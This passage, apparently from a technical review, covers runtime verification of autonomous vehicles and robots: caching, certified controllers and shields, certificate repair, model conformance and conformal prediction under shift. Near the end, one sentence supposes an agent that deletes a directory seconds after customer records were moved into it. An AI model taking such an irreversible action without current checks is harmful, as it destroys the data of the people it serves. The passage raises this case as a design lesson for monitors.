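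When an assumption about a road user changes, the program may have to compute all 51 sets for that road user again and run up to three overlap tests per interval, instead of the one in the standard version. It is therefore likely to be slowest just after another driver has broken a rule, when the car's stored fallback may also no longer be proven safe.

### Saving work in probabilistic checks

A self-adapting system can also reuse earlier results. Gerasimou tested three ways to reduce verification work on a simulated underwater vehicle that runs a check every 5 s.

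Caching stores each result with its sensor rates, configuration and requirement. When the same combination comes up again, the controller reuses the result. Gerasimou uses rates rounded to two decimal places. Coarser rounding would produce more matches, but each stored result would apply to a wider range of rates, and the system might break a limit at some of them.

Limited lookahead uses the time between checks to verify situations that may come next. It verifies the possible configurations at sensor rates slightly different from the current ones and adds the results to the cache. With three sensors, up to 8.6 million combinations can be close enough, so the program verifies only as many as it has time for.

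Nearly optimal reconfiguration ends the search at the first configuration that meets every limit and scores well enough. In the tests, "well enough" meant within the top tenth of the range of scores seen so far. For example, if scores have ranged from 1.5 to 5.5, the controller accepts any valid configuration that scores at least 5.1. The controller first needs a short learning period to find this range.

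*Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration* (Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks) describes 24 test scenarios, with three, four or six sensors and missions of up to 2,000 checks. In one three-sensor mission, the rates varied by up to 2% in normal operation, and sensors failed and recovered. Caching, alone or combined with either lookahead or nearly-optimal reconfiguration, reduced the number of verifications to between 5.2 and 7.6% of a full search. Outside the learning period, average response times fell to below 17.5% of those for a full search.

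When the rates varied by up to 10%, cache size became important. The table shows the number of verifications as a share of a full search.

| Method | Cache of 10,000 results | Cache of 100,000 | Cache of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| caching | 58.6% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| caching and lookahead | 58.6% | 30.1% | 17.6% |
| caching and nearly optimal search | 19 to 23% | 19 to 23% | 19 to 23% |

The lookahead figures exclude the verifications that the program runs between checks, so the vehicle may do more computation in total even though it responds faster. Nearly optimal search chose configurations whose cost was higher by an average of 28.3% in the three-sensor system and 34.2% in the six-sensor system. Those configurations still met the limits on accurate readings and energy, so the vehicle lost efficiency but not safety.

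These savings are also averages over sets of 100 checks. When a sensor suddenly fails, the new rates may be far from any in the cache. As Gerasimou acknowledges, ordinary verification then replaces lookahead. Nearly optimal search may also have to try every configuration if few or none pass. All three methods reduce the usual response time, but the deadline still has to allow for a full search, or the vehicle has to stop.

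### Rechecking only what has changed

Incremental checking divides the model into groups of states and recalculates only the groups that a change affects. One common method puts two states in the same group if the system can get from each to the other. For example, a robot might travel to a site, inspect it and return, never going back to an earlier phase. The chance of failure from any point depends only on what can still happen. If the journey out becomes riskier, the results for inspection and return remain valid, but if the return becomes riskier, the program has to recalculate all three phases, because the robot still has the return ahead of it during the first two.

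The savings therefore depend on where the change occurs and how finely the model divides. Gerasimou cites one tool for multi-component systems that took 10 to 60% as long as comparable methods in a wide range of scenarios. Dastranj, Alidoost Nia and Kargahi (2021), in *Finding the Best Partitioning Policy for Efficient Verification of Autonomous Systems*, show that the controller's policy also affects how the model divides. In one situation, their model of a solar-powered sensor network split into 66 groups of four states under one policy and 66 groups of eight states under another. Smaller groups should be quicker to recheck, but Dastranj and colleagues did not measure the time saved.

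Parametric checking does the slow computation before deployment, deriving a formula for the result, such as p/(p + 0.10) for the earlier robot mission. During operation, the program only inserts the current value of p. For a limit of 2%, it can just test whether p is at most 0.00204. Gerasimou cites experiments in which evaluating such formulas was several orders of magnitude faster than running a model checker.

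Unlike caching, this method also shortens the slowest check, because evaluating a formula takes the same time after a sudden failure as after a small change. Deriving the formula is the difficult part, because in the worst case its length grows faster than any fixed power of the number of states, although simplifying it at each step usually prevents this. The methods Gerasimou reviewed work only for models that move in discrete steps and keep the same structure, so they did not apply to the underwater vehicle's model, which runs in continuous time.

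### Certifying most situations beforehand

Engineers can also certify a controller for most situations before deployment and check only the rest during operation. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies this approach to robots that follow spoken or written instructions. A large neural network interprets the instruction and the camera image, but it is far too big for any current verifier, so a second network with only two layers of 32 neurons chooses the robot's action. The small network receives a short list of numbers from the large one, each between −1 and 1, along with simple sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles in 11 directions.

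The safety rules link readings to actions. For example, one rule forbids driving forward when an obstacle is within 0.2 m straight ahead. The small network has to satisfy the rule for every list of numbers the large network could output, so the proof does not depend on whether that output represents the scene correctly.

Before deployment, the verifier divides the small network's possible inputs into boxes and certifies each box where it finds that the network follows every rule. During operation, the robot carries out its chosen action if the current input is in a certified box. Otherwise, a program called a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The table shows the simulation results.

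| Task | Inputs certified beforehand | Time to certify | Actions replaced | Success without / with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving around a flat test arena | 99.4% | 23 s | 0.09% | 100% / 100% |
| indoor robot, custom large network | 78.9% | 1,522 s | 0.12% | 73.1% / 71.3% |
| indoor robot, ready-made large network | 91.2% | 2,691 s | 1.13% | 80.1% / 68.2% |
| outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 3,271 s | 0.74% | 89.6% / 87.2% |

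No robot using the shield broke a safety rule in any of the four tasks, while up to 2.7% of runs without the shield included a violation.

A larger certified share did not mean fewer interventions. The indoor robot with the ready-made network had 91.2% of its inputs certified, but the shield replaced more of its actions than in any other task, and its success rate fell by 12 percentage points. Interventions depend on which inputs the robot meets, whereas the certified share measures how much of the input space is covered. A robot that often drives close to obstacles may spend much of its time on uncertified inputs.

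Corsi and colleagues do not report how much computing time this division saves during operation. It saves time only if looking up a box is faster than checking the action directly. Checking their rules directly takes only a few comparisons, so the saving should be greater when the direct check is a reachability analysis. Even then, the deadline has to allow time for the direct check, because any input may fall outside the certified boxes.

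The certificate is also weaker than a sound proof. The verifier tests sample points within each box, and the stated aim is that at most 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule, with 99.99% confidence. The shield does not check actions in that 0.5%.

Corsi and colleagues also tested a version of the indoor controller, with 77.1% of its inputs certified, on a physical robot. The robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs both with and without the shield. Five of the 18 runs without the shield ended in a collision, and none of the runs with it did. This is encouraging, but with only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15% at 95% confidence.

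### Repairing a certificate when an obstacle appears

A certificate from before deployment covers only the unsafe states that the engineers knew about. If a rock later falls onto an inspection robot's daily route, the certificate does not rule out the controller steering into it. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that repairs the certificate once, instead of having the robot check for the rock on every trip.

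Their certificate is a neural barrier function like the one for the satellite, but with the signs reversed, so B is positive in unsafe states. The simulated systems move in discrete steps, so the condition limits B's value at each step instead of its rate of change. B must be at most λ times its previous value, where λ is between 0 and 1.

When a new obstacle appears, the program draws a box around it. Outside the box, the old controller and certificate stay in place. Inside it, the program looks for a new certificate and tries the cheapest repair first:

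1. It keeps the controller and recalculates only the last layer of an existing certificate network. The conditions are linear in the weights of this layer, so the program can write them down for a finite grid of states and solve a linear program. A safety margin covers the states between the grid points.
2. If there is no solution, it also adjusts the controller's weights and recalculates the last layer after each adjustment.
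3. If that fails too, it trains a new controller and certificate, but only for the box.

Finally, the program uses reachability analysis to find where the system can enter and leave the box, and checks that the values of the old and new certificates fit together at those crossings. Otherwise B could jump above zero when the system switches certificates.

Lv and colleagues tested the method on four simulated control tasks and added five obstacles to each, one after another. They compared the method with training a new controller and certificate for the whole state space.

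| Task | Repair for first obstacle | Repair for each later obstacle | Complete retraining for first obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14 to 15 s | 1,516 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 11 to 54 s | 1,310 s |
| car climbing a hill | 322 s | 28 to 29 s | 1,114 s |
| pendulum | 932 s | 83 to 86 s | none within two hours |

Complete retraining failed in all four tasks from the second obstacle on. The reported average speed-up of 17.3 therefore covers only three cases, in which repair was 3.5 to 26 times faster than retraining. Later repairs were quick because the program could start from the certificate it had already repaired.

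The size of the box also matters. For the hill-climbing car, a box 40% smaller than the standard one left no room for a repair, one 20% larger required changing the controller, and one 40% larger required local retraining. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box about twice the size of the obstacle.

In a comparison over 200 runs, repair took 95.7 s in total on the B1 task with three obstacles, while continual shielding took 573.2 s. All 200 runs succeeded after the repair, compared with 97% under shielding.

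The repair total of 95.7 s covers three repairs and their verification, while the shielding total of 573.2 s covers all the safety checks and 1,354 interventions during the 200 runs. Neither total includes the time to detect the obstacles. The repair total also excludes the 616.6 s spent creating the original certificate, which would raise it to 712.3 s, more than the shielding total.

Shielding took about 2.9 s per run, so repair takes less total time after about 33 runs if the robot already has a certificate, and after about 250 if it does not. Both methods succeeded in every run in ten of the twelve combinations of task and number of obstacles, so the difference in success came from the other two.

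Repair is therefore useful for obstacles that stay in place, but even the fastest repair took more than ten seconds, so it can't replace a check with a deadline of 0.1 s. Until the repair is finished, the robot has to wait, stay away from the obstacle or rely on a shield. Lv and colleagues recommend shielding for obstacles that soon disappear.

### When the network's own weights change

A controller may also change after deployment, because it continues to learn or developers update it. A proof about the old weights may not apply to the new ones. In a barrier certificate, the conditions on starting and unsafe states don't involve the controller, so they remain valid. The verifier only has to recheck the condition on the next step, and only where the controller's output may have changed.

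The second type of repair by Lv and colleagues includes this kind of re-verification. After each change to the controller's weights, the repair program recalculates the constraints and solves the linear program again. This took 41 to 55 s on B1 and B2. For the first obstacle in each of the other two tasks, the repair program found no solution within its time limits of 120 and 240 s and had to retrain the controller inside the box.

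A margin in the old proof can make a full recheck unnecessary. Suppose the next-step condition holds everywhere with 0.05 to spare, and the next value of B changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the controller's action. Any update that changes the action by at most 0.025 in every state then leaves the certificate valid. The verifier still has to prove that the update stays within this limit, which means comparing the old and new networks over the whole region.

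A higher learning rate does not necessarily lead to a new proof sooner. Lv and colleagues repeated the complete retraining with learning rates 10 and 100 times higher than in their main experiments. At the original rate, they obtained verified controllers for the first obstacle in three of the four tasks, after 22 to 29 minutes on average. At the higher rates, no run produced a verified controller within two hours.

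Engineers can avoid much of this work by keeping the parts that change often outside the proof. Corsi and colleagues' certificate covers every list of numbers the large network can send, so it should remain valid when developers retrain or replace that network, as long as the small one stays the same. They did not test this. Baheri and Wei's filter for tool-using agents has the same advantage. If the small network changes, the verifier must repeat the whole offline check, which took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes in the four simulated tasks. The robot can keep using the old weights until the new ones pass.

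## When can a passed check be wrong?

Even a sound check proves something only about its model. Althoff and Dolan state four assumptions that must hold before a "safe" verdict applies to the car itself:

- The sensors detect every road user who matters for the check, although measurements may contain errors within known bounds.
- The models include all the real behaviour that the car has to allow for if it is not to cause a crash.
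- The bounds on measurement errors and disturbances contain every real value, or do so with a stated probability, such as 99.999%.
- Other road users obey the traffic rules until the car detects a violation.

### A pedestrian the sensors missed

If the camera misses a pedestrian, the predicted regions do not account for that pedestrian, so a plan can pass even if it leads straight through where the pedestrian is standing. Repeating the check does not help while the camera keeps missing the pedestrian, because each new check uses a list of road users that omits them.

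Planners that allow for hidden road users solve only part of this problem, because they treat the visible part of the road as fully known. To detect a pedestrian who is in plain view but missed by the camera, the car needs a second type of sensor, such as radar, that does not fail in the same situations.

A wrong measurement can also make a passed check wrong. In the example of the robot and the wall, the second check returned "safe" because the robot could reach at most 7.3 m and the wall was at 8 m. If the sensor reads 1 m too low, the robot could actually reach 8.3 m and hit the wall.

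The previous check can reveal some of these faults. A robot that starts at 0 m must be between 1.55 and 2.45 m one second later, so a sensor accurate to 0.1 m must read between 1.45 and 2.55 m. Any other reading shows that a measurement, the model or one of the bounds is wrong. However, a sensor that has always read 1 m too low passes this test, because both readings contain the same error.

### Behaviour missing from the model

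In the example of fail-safe planning, a car driving at 15 m/s began braking at 76.5 m and stopped at 99 m, a metre short of an obstacle. The model assumed that the brakes respond instantly, but *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) reports a delay of 0.14 s for the hydraulic unit on a test bench. With that delay, the car would travel another 2.1 m before it began to slow down and would hit the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s.

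A passed check can be wrong if the real system behaves in a way its model does not allow. Model conformance rules this out by requiring the model to allow every behaviour of the real system. To test for conformance, engineers run the system, record its outputs, and compute the model's reachable set for the same starting state and inputs. If a recorded value lies outside the set, the model does not conform, and the engineers have to correct its equations or widen its bounds on disturbances.

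Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, keep the model's equations and use a linear program to find the bounds that give the smallest reachable sets that still cover all the recordings. Solving the program took seconds in most of their tests.

There are several degrees of conformance between a model and a real system. Reachset conformance requires every output of the real system to be in the model's reachable set at that moment. Trace conformance also requires the model to be able to produce the whole sequence of outputs. Suppose that a disturbance moves a pendulum to one side or the other, and that in the model the pendulum stays on that side for the next step. The reachable set then contains both sides at both steps. A recording in which the pendulum switches sides would pass the test for reachset conformance,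 although the pendulum never switches sides in any run of the model.

Reachset conformance is enough for a requirement such as "never enter this region". A requirement that relates events at different times, such as "stop within 3 s of a warning", needs trace conformance. For a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, models fitted only for reachset conformance could not reproduce any new recording as a whole sequence.

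Passing these tests does not prove conformance, because the next recording may contain something new. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) makes the same point: engineers can check conformance for the samples they have, but cannot prove it in general. They can only estimate how often the model will fail. If the program adjusts d bounds to fit n recordings, Lützow and colleagues show that the model covers, on average, at least

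1 − d/(n + 1)

of new recordings from the same source. Their pendulum model has five adjustable bounds, so 500 recordings guarantee an average of 99%. For a guarantee that does not rely on an average over possible sets of recordings, the same 500 give at least 95% coverage, with a chance of less than one in a million that this is wrong. Raising the 95% to 98% takes about 1,160 recordings. An average of 99.999%, the figure in Althoff and Dolan's example, would take about 500,000.

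The method was also tested on measurements from a large industrial robot arm. With 200 recordings, each consisting of five 0.1 s steps, the trace-conformant model reproduced about 98% of new recordings. A proof based on this model would therefore not apply to about one in fifty short stretches of movement.

Engineers can deliberately search for cases where a system's implementation behaves differently from its model. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) treats the test as a search for starting conditions and inputs that produce such differences. Any difference found shows where the model needs work, but failing to find one does not prove that the model and the implementation always match.

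Any change to the system can also invalidate earlier tests. On the brake test bench, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues fitted a model to six braking tests with different temperatures and surface conditions, and it also covered two tests they had held back. They then doubled a gain in the pressure controller, as a software update might. The pressure rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 s the old model no longer covered all the real behaviour.

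Lützow and colleagues repaired the model by widening its bounds to include a recording from the changed system, while keeping at least 99% of each old bound. Before such a recording exists, engineers can only add a margin based on their own judgement, which carries no statistical guarantee. The guarantee was already weak before the change, because its formula gives an average coverage of only 14% with six adjustable bounds and six recordings. Lützow and colleagues acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests, with varied brake commands.

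### Software that departs from its verified model

A proof often covers a simplified model of the control software instead of the code that runs in the car. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, measured how well the model and the code agree for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware's controller computes the steering and acceleration needed to follow a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed.

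The controller's own equations were too complicated for the proof, so Ishii used a simpler model that allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits. A proof assistant, KeYmaera X, established that the model stays close to the arc leading to its waypoint and has the right speed if it arrives. The proof applies to Autoware only while three conditions hold:

- *Init*: at the start, the waypoint is near the vehicle's current arc, and there is enough distance left to reach the target speed.
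- *Feas*: the waypoint stays near the arc whenever the steering changes, and the permitted range of speeds is wide enough for one control step.
- *Go*: acceleration stays between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s², the vehicle does not roll backwards, and there is still enough distance to reach the target speed.

Ishii ran 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, using a simple simulator and a more detailed one called AWSIM. A monitoring program divided the recordings into overlapping stretches, about 2,700 from the simple simulator and 2,000 from AWSIM. Each stretch followed the vehicle to its first target waypoint. The table gives the results for a tolerance of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed.

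| Conditions | Waypoint | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| all held | reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| all held | missed | 0% | 0% |
| *Feas* or *Go* failed on the way | reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| *Feas* or *Go* failed on the way | missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |
| *Init* failed | not counted | 9.4% | 11.2% |

The proof therefore did not apply to 16% of stretches in the simple simulator and 23% in AWSIM. With a stricter position tolerance of 0.05 m, these shares rose to 36% and 56%.

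One cause was acceleration outside the configured range. The controller's settings limited acceleration to 1 m/s² in either direction, but the logs occasionally contained values of up to 2.5 m/s². A proof that used the limit from the settings would not have applied to the vehicle in the simulator.

Whenever all the conditions held, the vehicle reached its waypoint. This is useful because the proof shows only that some sequence of accelerations would get the vehicle there, not that Autoware chooses one. But many of the stretches overlap or come from the same route, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests would. Planning or control also failed in 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM, so there are no logs for those tasks.

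The monitor analysed the recordings after each run. Ishii thinks it is fast enough to run in the vehicle, where a failed condition could trigger a fallback manoeuvre, but leaves that for later work.

### What the safety property leaves out

A check can be right about everything in its specification and still miss a danger that the specification omits. Ishii's proof covers only waypoint following, so a vehicle could satisfy it and still drive into a pedestrian standing on the route. Legal safety deliberately excludes collisions that other road users cause.

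A common requirement for mobile robots is passive safety, meaning no collision can happen while the robot is moving. A robot that stops in a doorway in front of an approaching hospital bed meets this requirement even if the bed then hits it. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) describes a stricter version, passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid a collision.

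A program can also satisfy a formula and still be unsafe because of how the formula is worded. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) verified a cruise control program against a requirement that, once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe so again or be braking. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a car that starts to brake a minute too late still satisfies the formula. The formula also refers to the program's beliefs about the road, which may be wrong.

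Engineers can fix this by adding the missing requirement, but they cannot use a verifier to find out which one is missing. They have to learn that from accidents, near misses and people who know the place where the system will operate. Each new requirement also leaves fewer acceptable plans, as the traffic rules did for Lin and colleagues' simulated car.

### Thirty-six thousand checks an hour

A very small chance of error in each check can become a large one over a journey. If a car runs ten checks a second and each verdict has a chance of one in a million of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong verdict in an hour is at most

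36,000 × 0.000001 = 0.036.

If each check has a one in 100,000 chance of error, which corresponds to the 99.999% in Althoff and Dolan's example, the hourly limit on the chance of an error is 0.36. To keep that limit at one in a million, each check's chance of error could be only about 3 in 100 billion. Conformal prediction would need about 36 billion held-out examples to give a bound with that miss rate.

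Adding up each check's chance of being wrong gives a valid upper limit on the chance that at least one is wrong, however the errors are related. The real chance may be much lower because successive checks overlap. With a horizon of 3.2 s and a new check every 0.1 s, 32 checks cover any given moment. If a gust exceeds the model's bounds at that moment, all 32 rest on the same false assumption, and the sum includes the chance of that gust 32 times.

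| Chance of error per check | Upper limit for an hour | If errors were independent | If errors always came in separate runs of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.036 | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.011 |

For errors of this kind, engineers can get a tighter limit by counting stretches of time instead of checks. An hour contains 1,125 consecutive stretches of 3.2 s, each as long as one check's horizon. If the chance of a gust beyond the bounds during one stretch is at most one in a million, the chance for the hour is at most about 0.0011. This calculation does not assume independence either. It does not work for errors in the starting measurement, because every check uses a new measurement that may be wrong.

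Treating all the checks as independent can greatly underestimate the danger. Suppose that one wrong verdict is harmless because the next check corrects it, and that a collision requires 30 wrong verdicts in a row. If the checks were independent and each had a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong, a collision would practically never happen. But a camera that misses a pedestrian in one image will often miss the same pedestrian in the next, and a wet road is still wet a tenth of a second later. Once one verdict is wrong for such a reason, the following ones are likely to be wrong too.

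### When conditions change

If a network learned to predict safety margins on dry roads and it starts to snow, the held-out examples no longer resemble current conditions. A conformal bound calibrated on those examples to fail in 1% of cases may then fail much more often.

Engineers can reweight the old examples to match current conditions if they know how much more or less common each situation has become. They rarely know this, and estimating the weights from data introduces errors that break the exact guarantee (Fang, 2026, *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series*).

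Robust methods need only a limit on how much worse the errors can get. In the earlier example, the bound on the network's error was 1.5 m. If snow can add at most 0.5 m to any error, a bound of 2.0 m keeps the same coverage. A plan with a predicted margin of 1.8 m would pass on a dry road but not in snow. The guarantee depends on the 0.5 m limit, which has to come from physics or experience.

The system's own safety margins can also cause a shift. A robot that keeps a larger distance from obstacles takes different paths, so its prediction errors may no longer resemble those the engineers used to calculate the distance. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) address this for teams of robots by calculating how much a change of margin can increase the errors and adding that amount to the new bound. The guarantee then holds for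 missions with the new margin, as long as nothing else changes.

Adaptive methods assume nothing about the change and react to their own mistakes. In the method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the program starts with the target miss rate α and adjusts the rate it uses after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Zₜ).

Here αₜ is the miss rate for prediction t, Zₜ is 1 if the true value fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the program reacts. A miss lowers the rate, which widens the next interval. With a target of 1% and γ = 0.005, two misses in a row at the start lower the rate from 0.01 to 0.0001. For a rate that low, 999 held-out errors give no finite bound, so no plan can pass. The car has to rely on its fallback until the rate is high enough again, which takes 18 more predictions, or 1.8 s at ten checks a second.

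The method guarantees that the share of misses in the first T predictions is at most α + (α + γ)/(γT). For an hour of checks, that allows 363 misses instead of 360. But the misses can come close together. During a long calm period the program narrows its intervals, and a sudden change can then cause many misses in a row. The program also needs prompt feedback on whether each prediction was right. If it predicts the smallest distance over the next 3 s, that feedback is available only when those 3 s are over.

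Fang proves that no method can protect every single prediction against an unknown change. For any method that gives a finite interval at a certain moment, there is a possible process that looks exactly like the unchanged one up to that moment and then almost certainly produces a value outside the interval. The method must set the interval before the true value appears, and nothing in the data so far distinguishes the two processes.

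Fang therefore uses a method that instead keeps the average chance of a miss since the start below the target at every moment, with high confidence. That average must stay below the target even after one sudden failure, so with a target of 1% the method has to give infinite intervals for roughly the first hundred predictions. A car using it for its checks could not approve any plan for the first ten seconds.

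| Method | What engineers must know about the change | What the method guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| standard conformal prediction | that there is none | a miss rate for the next prediction |
| reweighted | how the frequency of each situation has changed | a miss rate for the next prediction |
| robust | the most it can add to an error | a miss rate for the next prediction |
| adaptive | nothing | a share of misses in the long run |
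| Fang's method | nothing | an average chance of a miss, at every moment |

An average miss rate is a poor measure of safety, because it can be low even when every miss comes at a dangerous moment. A car that predicts correctly for 59 minutes and wrongly for the 36 seconds in which a lorry cuts in has a miss rate of about 1%.

Fang's proof requires that the true value can jump by any amount. But tyres limit how far another car can move in a given time, so a set-based prediction that uses only this limit stays valid even if a calm driver suddenly becomes aggressive.

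### Monitoring the assumptions themselves

A program can check during operation whether a proof's assumptions still hold. Ferrando and colleagues did this for the cruise control. They assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and never accelerates when it is unsafe. With these assumptions, the model checker explored 1,677 states instead of 4,906 and took about 8 minutes instead of 31.

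Ferrando and colleagues then changed the program so that the driver could always override it. The new version met its requirement only under the assumption that the driver does not accelerate in unsafe conditions. In a motorway simulator, a driver who did so could cause a crash. The monitor reported the violation of this assumption when the unsafe acceleration happened, which correctly showed that the proof no longer applied but gave no advance warning. They also note that a violation is not always dangerous, since pressing both pedals may do no harm.

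Aniculaesei and colleagues simulated a robot that assumed obstacles move at no more than 0.2 m/s and braked early enough to allow for that speed. If the robot takes 2 s to stop, for example, it leaves 0.4 m for an approaching obstacle, but an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s covers 1 m in that time. A monitor made the robot brake as soon as it observed an obstacle moving faster than 0.2 m/s within a certain radius. A suitable radius reduced collisions, but some still occurred when the radius was too small or the obstacle too fast.

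Some assumptions are about an error rate, so no single observation can show that they have failed. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor such assumptions with a score that starts at 1 and rises with each error. Suppose the permitted miss rate is 1%. In one version of the test, each miss multiplies the score by 1.99 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.99. If the miss rate is at most 1%, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the monitor raises an alarm at that value.

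If the miss rate jumps to 10% just as this test begins, the score takes about 50 predictions to reach 20. At ten predictions a second, that is 5 s, longer than the 3 s the car needs to stop from 15 m/s. Detection takes longer if the score has already fallen during a long period with few misses, but larger or adaptive multipliers can speed it up. Timans and colleagues can bound the detection time only under certain conditions. Their monitor is therefore better suited to deciding when to recalibrate a model than to triggering an emergency stop.

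A monitor can prevent harm from a failed assumption only if there is enough time to detect the failure and respond before the harm occurs. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that checking an assumption at intervals cannot protect an irreversible action if the assumption can fail arbitrarily fast just before the action. For example, an agent might confirm that a directory contains only test files and delete it a second later, after another program has moved customer records there. A lock that keeps the directory unchanged between the check and the deletion would prevent this, while more frequent checks would only make it less likely.

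The same work distinguishes an assumption that holds from one whose status is unknown, for instance because a sensor has stopped sending data. A monitor that reports only violations would report nothing in either case. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify, for every monitored assumption, the signal and how often it arrives, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who must resolve the problem. It also suggests tracking how often a safety filter intervenes. More frequent interventions can mean that safety margins are shrinking, even if none counts as a failure.

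Even a prompt warning may come too late if the fallback relies on the assumption that has failed. Suppose snow reduces a car's braking deceleration from 5 to 3 m/s². From 15 m/s, the car now needs 37.5 m to stop instead of 22.5 m, so a fallback verified for a dry road allows 15 m too little. If the monitor detects the loss of grip only when the car starts its emergency braking, no verified manoeuvre is left. The monitor therefore has to estimate grip earlier, for example from wheel slip during gentle braking, while the car still has room to slow down.
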